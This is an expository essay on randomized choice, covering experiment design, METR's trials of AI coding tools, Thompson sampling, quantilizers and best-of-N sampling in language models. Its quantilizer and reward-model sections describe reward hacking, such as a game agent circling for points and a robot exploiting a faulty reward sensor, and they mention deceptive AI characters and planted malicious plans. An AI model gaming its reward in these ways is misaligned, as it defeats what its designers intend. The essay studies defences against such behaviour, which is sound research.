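Many experimenters use a cruder method called *rerandomization*. They draw an assignment, check whether the groups look similar, and draw again if they don't. The inspector in the earlier game ruined a good policy by redrawing whenever the result was inconvenient, and rerandomization carries a similar risk. If an experimenter redraws until the groups match almost perfectly, only a few assignments can ever be chosen, so very little randomness remains.

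Banerjee and colleagues show that if an experimenter draws K random assignments of N participants and keeps the best balanced one, the expected payoff falls short of the best possible by at most 2√(ln K / N), under any prior. With 1,000 participants, this limit is 0.14 for 100 draws and 0.24 for a million. The guarantee weakens slowly as K increases, and disappears only when K grows exponentially with N.

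One rule of thumb is to draw no more than 100 random assignments, or no more than the number of participants if that is smaller, and use the one with the best balance. The best of 100 draws has a 99.4% chance of being among the best-balanced 5% of assignments. Another method is to generate many assignments, keep the best-balanced 5% and pick one of those at random. Both methods avoid a fixed target for balance, which might be so strict that almost no assignment meets it.

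The limit on the loss holds however the experimenter chooses among the K draws. The experimenter could let a funder or local official who dislikes lotteries pick a favorite from 100 random assignments, and the guarantee would be only slightly weaker. The experimenter should write down the selection rule in advance, because calculating how surprising a result is requires repeating the whole procedure, including the selection, many times on a computer.

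Kallus objects that rerandomization doesn't minimize the worst-case error when two or more traits matter, and prefers to have a computer optimize the assignment probabilities. His method is more precise but more complicated. I think a limited number of redraws is a good compromise for most trials, provided the experimenter reports them. According to Banerjee and colleagues, many researchers don't report their redraws.

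### Testing an AI tool

A designer who wants to know whether a training change makes a model better at a set of tasks often doesn't have to decide which model gets which task, because the old and new models can both attempt every task from the same starting point. Training runs still vary by chance, but the designer can repeat them. This comparison doesn't work with people, because someone who has solved a problem with an AI tool can't then solve it for the first time without one.

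METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial of this kind in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

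The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even afterwards, the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. A Bayesian who designed the trial around any of the forecasts would have started from a badly misspecified prior.

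Random assignment mattered here because the programmers knew which tasks suited AI. If they had chosen when to use it, the comparison would have mixed the tool's effect with the tasks' difficulty. Alternating between "AI" and "no AI" would have allowed AI just as often, but a programmer who knew the next task had to be done without AI could have made it an easy one. Becker and colleagues also asked for the list of tasks before flipping the coin, so that access to AI could not change what counted as a task.

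Random assignment cannot correct for tasks left out of the experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. For example, suppose ten tasks take ten hours each without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them, so it saves 25% overall. If the programmer withholds three of those five, a perfectly run trial on the other seven will find a saving of only 14%.

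The problem got worse as the tools improved. In August 2025, METR started a second trial, which covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks and paid $50 an hour instead of the first trial's $150. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Figures published with the announcement (METR, 2026) show that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero.

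Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks, so METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is worse than withholding tasks in advance, because it happens after the random assignment and makes the two groups of finished tasks no longer comparable, even for the tasks that entered the trial.

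METR considered assigning each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. That would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and comparing people gives noisier results than comparing tasks. It also considered giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of that design, in which each participant had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using one of two AI models chosen at random. Participants could not hold back hard tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. People using the newer model, Fable 5, matched the eight-hour results of people using Opus 4.6 in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast.

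The result of this design applies only to a single task. The same is true of an earlier trial, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), which had 96 Google engineers do one complex task and found that AI features cut their time by about 21%. That finding is compatible with METR's first trial, since the task, the tools and the people were different. Random assignment makes the groups within a trial comparable, but it can't show that the trial resembles the situation the designer cares about.

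Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025), in *Learning What to Learn*, study how to choose experiments when the researcher must fill such gaps with other evidence that may be biased. Their method compares each plan with what someone who knew the limit on the bias could have achieved, and picks the plan with the best worst-case ratio. The chosen plan is a fixed division of the budget among experiments. They also avoid relying on a prior about the bias, but they do so by spreading the sample across experiments, and they randomize only within each experiment.

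### Exploring while acting

In a trial, the experimenter finishes learning before choosing a policy. Many AI systems have to learn while they work, and they may miss a success each time they try an unfamiliar option. A popular method is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson published in 1933. The system chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

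Suppose a system has four searches left. Its old search tool succeeds 60% of the time. It also has a new tool it has never used, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Thompson sampling starts with the new tool 40% of the time. It would choose the new tool again 64% of the time after one success with it, and 16% of the time after one failure.

| Method | Expected successes in four searches |
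| --- | --- |
| Use the new tool until it fails, then the old one | 2.43 |
| Always use the old tool | 2.40 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.33 |

The top row shows the best possible plan, which involves no randomization. Thompson sampling does worse than not exploring at all, partly because it may still try the less promising tool on the last search, when there are no later searches to benefit from what it learns. For the same reason, Icard's diner should order the dish that seems best on a last visit.

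Over thousands of searches, the early waste matters much less. Thompson sampling is also easy to run, whereas finding the exact best plan is computationally intractable for many sequential problems. That is a good practical reason to use it, but exploring helps because it tries uncertain options, and a fixed schedule can do that too. For example, a system could try each tool 20 times and keep the one that did better.

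Random choices have another use if the system records the probability of each one. A designer can then estimate how a different policy would have performed without running it. Let xᵢ be the i-th request, aᵢ the option the system chose, pᵢ the probability with which it chose that option, and rᵢ the result. The estimated value of a new deterministic policy π over n requests is

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] / pᵢ,

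where the bracket counts 1 if the new policy would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise. Dividing by pᵢ makes each rare choice stand in for the similar requests on which the system chose differently.

Suppose the system handled 1,000 hard requests, using the new tool with probability 0.2, and 1,000 easy ones, using it with probability 0.8. The new tool solved 100 of its 200 hard requests and 720 of its 800 easy ones, or 82% overall. That rate is higher than it would have been on all 2,000 requests, because the tool was used mostly on easy ones. The formula estimates that always using the tool would have solved (100/0.2 + 720/0.8)/2,000, or 70%, of the requests. If the system had used the new tool only on easy requests, no formula could have estimated its performance on hard ones without assuming that the two kinds are alike.

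Using the new tool on every fifth hard request would also have provided the missing data, as long as hard requests didn't arrive in a matching pattern. A random draw removes that condition. But the estimate becomes very noisy when the probabilities are small, since each result from an option chosen 1% of the time is multiplied by 100. Thompson sampling soon almost never chooses a losing option, so its records contain little data on how that option would do later. A designer who wants useful records can set a minimum probability for every option. If one tool's success rate is 10 percentage points lower, using it 5% of the time lowers the average success rate by half a point.

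## Quantilizers: drawing a plan at random from the best few per cent

The search tools in the last example either solved a request or didn't, so the system had a reliable measure of success. Designers often have only a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that may differ from what they want. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives examples from outside AI, such as test scores in place of education and step counts in place of health. *Reward hacking* means scoring high on the proxy reward while doing badly at what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions a program trained on a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score and losing every race.

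In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit this. Her *quantilizer* draws its action at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a *base distribution* γ, a trusted set of probabilities over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
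2. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
3. Keep the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability.
4. Draw one of these actions in proportion to its base probability.

An action a above the cutoff therefore has probability Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and an action below it has probability 0. If the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets the probability needed to bring the total to 1. With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that the base distribution might produce. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's article, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

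### The limit on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the *hidden cost* of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. The *density ratio* Q(a)/γ(a) measures how many times more likely the quantilizer makes an action than the base distribution does, and it is never more than 1/q. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore

E_Q[c] = Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σₐ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) E_γ[c].

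On average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The designer only needs to know that the base distribution does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher average proxy reward with the same protection. Suppose a method S must keep its expected cost to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution γ, whatever the hidden costs are. If all the cost falls on a single action a, this requires S(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The cost could fall on any action, so the cap applies to every action. S therefore maximizes its average proxy reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the caps allow, moving down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

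Suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The top plan has a proxy reward of 100, the next 99.9, and so on down to 0.1. One plan has a hidden cost of 1,000, and nobody knows which. The last column of the table is the average proxy reward minus the highest possible expected cost.

| Method | Average proxy reward | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
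| Draw from all 1,000 plans | 50.05 | 1 | 49.05 |
| Draw from the top 100 (q = 0.1) | 95.05 | 10 | 85.05 |
| Draw from the top 10 (q = 0.01) | 99.55 | 100 | −0.45 |
| Take the top plan | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

A q of about 0.14 gives the best guarantee, 85.9. A smaller q gains little proxy reward here and adds a lot of risk. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes setting q from a bound on how unreliable the proxy reward is, but a designer without such a bound has to guess.

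The guarantee also limits only the average harm. If the harmful plan is among the top 100, the 0.1-quantilizer picks it one time in 100 and then causes the full harm of 1,000.

### What a Bayesian would do instead

The theorem holds however the hidden harm is placed, even by an adversary who knows the base distribution, the ranking and q but must place the harm before the draw. A Bayesian would instead ask where the harm is likely to be. The table compares four methods under two priors and in the worst case.

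| Method | Harm equally likely on any plan | Harm certainly among the top 20 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the top plan | 99 | 50 | −900 |
| Take the plan ranked 21st | 97 | 98 | −902 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 94.05 | 85.05 | 85.05 |
| Draw from all 1,000 plans | 49.05 | 49.05 | 49.05 |

A Bayesian who believes harm is equally likely on every plan assigns each plan an expected loss of 1 and picks the top-scoring plan. A Bayesian who believes harm is concentrated among the top-scoring plans picks the best plan below that dangerous range. Neither randomizes, and they would lose 4.95 and 12.95 points respectively by using the quantilizer.

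The second prior is often the more realistic one, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research program AI Safety Camp, simulates this. In one example, the proxy reward equals the true value plus an error whose typical size varies from action to action. The expected true value rises with the score at first, then falls back toward the average, because an extremely high score is more likely to reflect a large error. The best choice is therefore an action with a moderate score. The report concludes that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true value should always maximize the expected true value, and that doing so already corrects for the proxy's errors.

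Such beliefs are hard to get. The same report observes that an agent that maximizes expected value under a misspecified prior is again maximizing a proxy. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks why a mixture of approximately correct goals should be safe to maximize if none of them is safe to maximize alone. In the example, a Bayesian who believes that the danger stops at rank 20 picks rank 21, and loses everything if the danger extends that far.

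Errors tend to gather at the top of the ranking, but that alone doesn't justify a random draw, because a designer who expects it can use a fixed rule that picks a plan further down. The draw is needed when the plan that rule picks might be the harmful one. An opponent who has learned the rule could plant a malicious plan and adjust it until it has the rank the rule picks, such as 21st. The rule could also pick a harmful plan by coincidence, and a designer who can't say how likely that is may prefer the guarantee that the draw provides.

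### Separating closeness from chance

A quantilizer combines two protections. It stays close to the base distribution, and it draws at random.

Staying close to the base distribution rules out plans that no trusted source would produce. Suppose a powerful search finds a plan that no person would ever choose, with a proxy reward of 10,000 and a hidden harm of a million. A maximizer would choose this plan, but the quantilizer never would, because the plan has a base probability of zero. A fixed rule that takes the 21st of the 1,000 human plans would also never choose it, so this protection doesn't require a random draw.

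The draw protects against a bad plan among those that remain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the candidates to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, from which a random pick is very likely safe. Taking the nearest apple is just as safe unless something has put the rotten one there, so the draw is valuable when that is a real possibility. A fixed choice makes one plan 1,000 times as likely as the base distribution does, while the 0.1-quantilizer makes no plan more than ten times as likely.

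Rewarding a system for resembling people is not a substitute for choosing its action at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a system that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human behavior may still settle on one action, and that action may carry all the hidden cost. When the actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so the expected cost of choosing any single action has no upper limit.

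The same-frequency test gives a different answer for many uses than for one. For a single use, only a random draw guarantees a limit on the expected harm. But suppose 100 users face the same choice, and a fixed schedule gives each of them a different one of the top 100 plans. At most one user gets the harmful plan, so the average harm is at most 10, as with the quantilizer. If the harmful plan is in the top 100, exactly one user gets it under the schedule, while independent draws leave a 63% chance that at least one does. The schedule keeps the average guarantee as long as the harmful plan is the same for everyone, but loses it if an opponent knows which plan each user will get and can make that one harmful.

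### When the proxy errs in both directions

Taylor's theorem assumes that the proxy reward never underrates an action. Carey's *robust reward problem* drops this assumption. An action's true value is its proxy reward U(a) plus an implicit reward I(a), which the designer never wrote down and which can be positive or negative. The agent also has demonstrations of the task, which serve as the base distribution D. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their average implicit reward is at least −k. This condition allows a teacher to forget to mention a mistake, as long as the teacher doesn't keep making it in the demonstrations. The agent maximizes the true value that it can guarantee for every implicit reward consistent with the demonstrations.

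If no implicit reward exceeds c, a q-quantilizer guarantees at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With c = 0, this is Taylor's case. The last term matters a great deal when q is small. In the example with 1,000 plans, k = 1. If some plans may also be up to 5 points better than their scores, all 900 plans outside the top 100 could have this hidden benefit. The top 100 could then have an average hidden cost of 55, and the demonstrations would still look just as good overall. The 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee falls from 85.05 to 40.05, below the 49.05 from copying the demonstrations. The designer can recover part of the loss by raising q to about 0.35, which guarantees 70.4.

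Carey proved that quantilizing is not the best method in two other cases. When hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top plan or copying the demonstrations. For example, if no plan is more than 30 points worse than its score, taking the top plan guarantees 70, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 65.05, and copying the demonstrations still guarantees 49.05. When neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only copying the demonstrations guarantees anything.

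These results weaken the case for quantilizers in open-ended tasks. People's ordinary decisions can have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad, which may roughly cancel out in the base distribution. A quantilizer may keep the bad effects and lose the good ones. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses that Taylor acknowledged. The theorem is most useful for narrow tasks, in which a person can do well but is unlikely to do much better than the score suggests.

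### Many choices in a row

Taylor also acknowledged a weakness with repeated decisions. Suppose a trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its base distribution is a fair coin. A 0.5-quantilizer keeps the better-scoring half of the distribution, which is a single action, so no randomness remains. Each decision is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. But after 20 minutes, the system is certain to have produced a sequence that the coin would produce about once in a million tries.

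If a system quantilizes each of T steps separately, its expected harm can reach (1/q)ᵀ times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the factor is ten billion. The increase can be this large only if the harm depends on the combination of steps. In an extreme case, the record of trades might happen to spell out a malicious program, which another computer then runs. If the harms from individual trades simply add up, the 0.5-quantilizer's total expected harm is at most twice that of choosing each trade by coin flip.

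One remedy is to quantilize once over complete sequences of actions, which brings the factor back to 1/q. For two choices with q = 1/8, quantilizing each separately allows a factor of 64, while quantilizing the pair allows only 8. The system then earns less proxy reward, because it can no longer take nearly the best action at every step, and it must search a much larger set of options. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy (2018) shows that the computation can be manageable if the costs of different steps are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best quantilizing policy in environments with a finite number of states. But independence is a strong assumption, since a patient adversary or a long plan could make the cost of one step depend on another.

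### Whether the base distribution is safe

The theorem limits a quantilizer's harm only relative to that of its base distribution, so the guarantee is weak if the base distribution is dangerous. Even a base distribution that is safe on average can be a problem when the task is hard. Kwa (2024), in *The murderous shortcut*, considers tasks for which most of the plans that succeed are unsafe. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 would cure a disease, and 60% of those would do terrible harm along the way. If all other plans are harmless, the base distribution does harm only 0.06% of the time. A quantilizer that draws only from the successful plans does harm 60% of the time. This is 1,000 times as often, the most the bound allows, and choosing at random doesn't help because most of the candidates are harmful.

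The designer also has to decide what the system draws from. In an example adapted from Everitt and colleagues, 99 of 100 doors lead to a room where a faulty sensor reports a high reward, and one leads to a room that really is good. Picking a door at random leads to the faulty sensor 99% of the time, while picking a room at random does so half the time. Everitt and colleagues point out that drawing among high-scoring policies has the same flaw if many of them get their reward from the same faulty place.

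A uniform distribution over everything that could happen would be a particularly poor base distribution. It would make the quantilizer random enough, but it isn't close to anything that people trust. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules in its results on power-seeking.

Taylor suggested human behavior as a base distribution, which language models can now approximate in practice. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, imagines asking a model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would carry out a task, sampling many answers and keeping one of the best. Some answers may describe someone who only seems good. As q falls, the system draws on rarer and more capable characters, and one of these could be a deceptive AI posing as a capable human. Jermyn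 concludes that quantilizing increases such a model's danger about as much as it increases its power.

A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't start from a model of human behavior, and that a quantilizer should be safer than those if the training data are safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. This is fair, but it implies that most of the safety comes from the data. A very accurate model of one person could also be a problem, because it might put nearly all its probability on one action and leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

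### How much a small q allows

Some critics think the quantilizer's limit on optimization is too weak. They argue that a system limited to sending a 20-bit number could still identify the best plan on a list of a million drawn at random from the base distribution, since 20 bits are enough to number about a million items. That plan would typically rank in the top millionth of the base distribution, so the system would do about as well as a quantilizer with a q of one in a million. Safety researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling powerful AI systems by restricting their output and generally found this unsatisfactory, and the critics see no reason to trust a quantilizer more.

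The harm that 20 bits of selection can do depends on the list. If the list contains a million human attempts at a task, the system can at best choose the most successful one, but if it contains short computer programs, one of them might be a powerful maximizer. The argument shows that a small q is not safe in itself, which Taylor's theorem already implies, since a q of one in a million multiplies the permitted harm by a million.

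A related objection is that a system that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the job. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the base distribution rarely does. That holds for a moderate q, but if one human plan in 1,000 hands the task to a maximizer and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with a q of one in 1,000 will always choose one of them.

A very small q also takes a lot of computation. A system that samples from a model needs about 100 attempts on average to find one plan in the top 1%, and about a million to find one in the top millionth. Jermyn doubts that this would compete with training a larger model.

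### Corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to an agent that explores its surroundings and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each state it visits. In a few *corrupt* states, the observed reward is wrong. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any state could be corrupt in any way, no agent could do well. The robot could not tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes was false.

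They therefore assumed that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, that the agent can stay wherever it likes and that high rewards are common. Their quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass this threshold. In the worst case, every corrupt state is among them and is really worth 0. The agent's expected true reward is then still at least

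δ(1 − f/(1 − δ)),

which is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 on average.

Under the same assumptions, a Bayesian agent can end up with almost no true reward, even if it treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. It can't find out which states are corrupt, so for almost any prior it comes to prefer one particular state, which may be corrupt. This result concerns the worst environment in a class, so it does not contradict the Bayesian proof. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random. They compare their method to quicksort with a random pivot.

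They tested the method in a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. All other tiles were worth 0.1. *Q-learning*, a standard method, estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It mostly chose the action with the highest estimate, while the *softmax* version chose at random, favoring actions with higher estimates. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

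| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The softmax agent's poor results show that randomness alone isn't enough. The quantilizer did much better when there were more goal tiles than corrupt ones, but its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, it fell far short of the 0.45 expected from choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile, so the trained agent didn't always perform as the theory predicts.

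The same work describes a better solution for agents that can check their rewards. A robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, and the faulty sensor in the shower wouldn't affect the answer. If the agent can learn each state's reward from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt, it can work out the true rewards, by majority vote if necessary, and maximize them without quantilizing.

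### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In a driving task, the proxy rewarded a car for being further to the right, and a maximizer parked it on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line. In a walking task, the proxy rewarded forward lean, and the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely, a trick the designer was assumed to dislike.

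The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored in the top fraction q on the proxy reward. There were 901 demonstrations of driving, 3,835 of walking and 380 of pinball. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat a system that imitated every demonstration at walking, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system at driving and pinball. Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there could only lower the total.

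The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is too generous, given its losses to plain imitation. The walking result is also weak evidence for randomizing, because the trained system controlled the walker using the average of the predicted movements at each joint instead of drawing one at random. Its success therefore came from learning from a better set of demonstrations, which is the closeness half of the method.

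### The idea in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong's overview *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Recent work still aims to limit optimization, but often by other means. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a principled limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI. One of their reasons is that training never produces a system that exactly satisfies its objective, even if developers specify that objective perfectly.

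*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains the closest recent result to Taylor's. It proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. But an agent constrained to stay close enough to a base distribution can use the same proxy to improve on present performance. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law". It supports one half of the quantilizer's design, which is staying close to a base distribution. Like Taylor's theorem, it leaves the designer to work out how close the agent must stay.

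*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses chance for a different purpose, which is to explore safely. Its agent normally follows the best policy under its own prior, but at random times it hands control to one of several trusted mentors, and it does this less often as time goes on. It also hands over control whenever its estimate of future reward falls too low, because it can then no longer be confident that its own policy is safe. This second handover follows a fixed rule and is meant to keep the agent from doing anything unprecedented.

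*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a fixed rule to choose among a language model's candidate responses. It subtracts a penalty from each candidate's estimated reward, with a larger penalty for responses unlike those the model typically gives, and selects the candidate with the highest result. This resembles the Bayesian's choice of the 21st plan because it avoids suspiciously high scores without drawing at random from the remaining candidates. The rule lacks Taylor's guarantee against harm that falls on the selected response, so its safety depends on the penalty being large wherever the reward estimate is badly wrong.

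## Sampling instead of taking the top score in language models

A language model provides a ready-made base distribution because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers can sample as many answers as their computing power allows. They often have a proxy reward too, usually the score from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Several common methods combine the base distribution and the proxy reward in much the same way as a quantilizer.

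### Best-of-N

The simplest of these methods is *best-of-N*, which draws N answers from the model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The only random step is drawing the candidates, but that is enough to give a guarantee like the quantilizer's. Let γ(y) be the probability that the model produces answer y in one draw. Best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N draws is y, and the chance of that is at most Nγ(y). The density ratio is therefore never more than N, and for any hidden cost c that is never negative,

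E_best-of-N[c] ≤ N E_γ[c].

This is the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but the two methods spread their probability differently. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the density for best-of-N when no scores tie. An answer at percentile u of the proxy reward (from 0 to 1) has a density ratio of Nuᴺ⁻¹, which reaches N only at u = 1. The quantilizer's ratio is N throughout the top 1/N. With N = 100, best-of-N returns an answer from the top 1% only 63% of the time.

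Taylor's theorem implies that the quantilizer should get more proxy reward than best-of-N under the same cap, and it does with the 1,000 plans from the previous section. Best-of-10 has an average proxy reward of 91.0 and guarantees a true value of 81.0, while the 0.1-quantilizer has an average proxy reward of 95.05 and guarantees a true value of 85.05. But best-of-N is easier to run, since it doesn't require estimating where the top tenth begins.

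The bound is of little use when N is large. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the bound for best-of-1,000 allows a harmful answer every time. The bound also depends on the candidates being unpredictable. If a system used the same random seed for every request, someone who knew the seed could work out which answer would win and make that answer the harmful one.

### Softer selection and penalties

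*Soft best-of-N* also draws N candidates, but then picks among them at random, favoring higher scores. If candidate i has proxy reward rᵢ, its chance of selection is

exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ).

With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, which is equivalent to drawing one answer from the model. As λ grows, the method approaches best-of-N. With λ = 1, candidates with scores of 1, 2 and 3 are chosen with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The density ratio is still at most N, because the answer must be one of the N candidates.

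*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) gets exactly the same probabilities as soft best-of-N by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution of the right scale to each score and returning the candidate with the highest noisy score.

Developers can also train the model itself to earn a high proxy reward, as they do in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the trained policy π maximizes

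E_π[r] − β KL(π‖γ), where KL(π‖γ) = Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/γ(y)).

The *KL divergence*, measured in nats, is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to γ(y) exp(r(y)/β). Soft best-of-N with λ = 1/β approaches this policy as N grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper bound of ln N − 1 + 1/N on the KL divergence of best-of-N itself. For N = 100 the bound is 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for the matching quantilizer.

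A *chi-squared* penalty replaces the KL divergence with ½E_γ[(π(y)/γ(y) − 1)²], which grows much faster when a density ratio is large. The best policy is then

π(y) = γ(y) max(0, (r(y) − t)/β),

where the cutoff t makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers that score below t get no probability, as with a quantilizer, but those above it get more the higher they score.

### Why the penalties lead to random choices

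Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability, their proxy rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The table shows the value of each objective.

| Probability of the higher-scoring answer | Reward minus KL penalty | Reward minus chi-squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Under the KL penalty, always giving the same answer scores 0.31 for one answer and −0.69 for the other, an average of −0.19, while choosing between them with a fair coin scores 0.50. The objective therefore violates Icard's convexity condition, so the Bayesian proof doesn't apply to it. The advantage of randomizing comes entirely from the penalty, because the reward term is linear in the probabilities.

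This doesn't yet explain why anyone should care about the penalty. A user who receives a good answer is no worse off because the system was certain to give it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, supply a reason for the chi-squared version. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on answer y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[e] = E_γ[(π/γ)e] ≤ √(E_γ[(π/γ)²]) · √(E_γ[e²]).

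Developers can estimate the second factor, the typical error on the original model's answers. The first factor is the square root of one plus twice the chi-squared penalty, so limiting the penalty limits the average error on the new policy's answers, regardless of which answers have the errors. For a policy that always returns the same answer y, the first factor is 1/√γ(y), which is very large for any long text, so a deterministic policy gets almost no guarantee.

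Choosing randomly therefore protects against errors that fall where they do the most harm, as it does with the quantilizer. A designer with a trusted prior over the errors would not need this protection.

The KL penalty gives weaker protection than the chi-squared penalty because it limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and original probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL policy can make a rare answer about 22,000 times as likely as the original model does, while the chi-squared policy makes no answer more than 11 times as likely.

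### What happens as N grows

Huang and colleagues prove that more candidates improve best-of-N only up to a point. More draws make a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, but they also give the reward model more chances to mistakenly score a worse answer highest. The loss from these errors can grow in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean a loss of 0.1 with 100 candidates and 0.9 with 8,192.

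Their alternative samples from the chi-squared policy without retraining the model. It draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff t. It then considers the answers one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to max(0, (r − t)/β), and returns the first one it accepts. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The cutoff is 0.5, so the method never returns the two lowest answers and returns the highest three times as often as the second highest. Its guarantee does not weaken as N grows, because β limits how strongly the method favors high scores, and N only affects how accurately it samples from the policy.

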